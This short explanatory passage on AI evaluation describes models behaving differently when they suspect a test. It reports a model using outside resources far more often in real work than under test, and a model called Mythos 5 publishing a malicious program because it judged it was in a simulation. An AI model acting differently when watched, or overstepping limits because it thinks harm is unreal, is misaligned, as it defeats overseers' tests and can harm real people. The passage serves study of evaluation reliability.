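The test would measure a rate of 3%, but the model would use outside resources seven times as often in real work that it did not suspect was a test. Babcock and colleagues warned of this problem in 2016.

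A model that suspects it is being tested might also break more rules than it would in real work. Mythos 5 published its malicious program after concluding that it was in a simulation and that the program would harm nobody. A developer could look for this effect by comparing scenarios in which a model mentions a test with those in which it does not, but a model may suspect a test without saying so.
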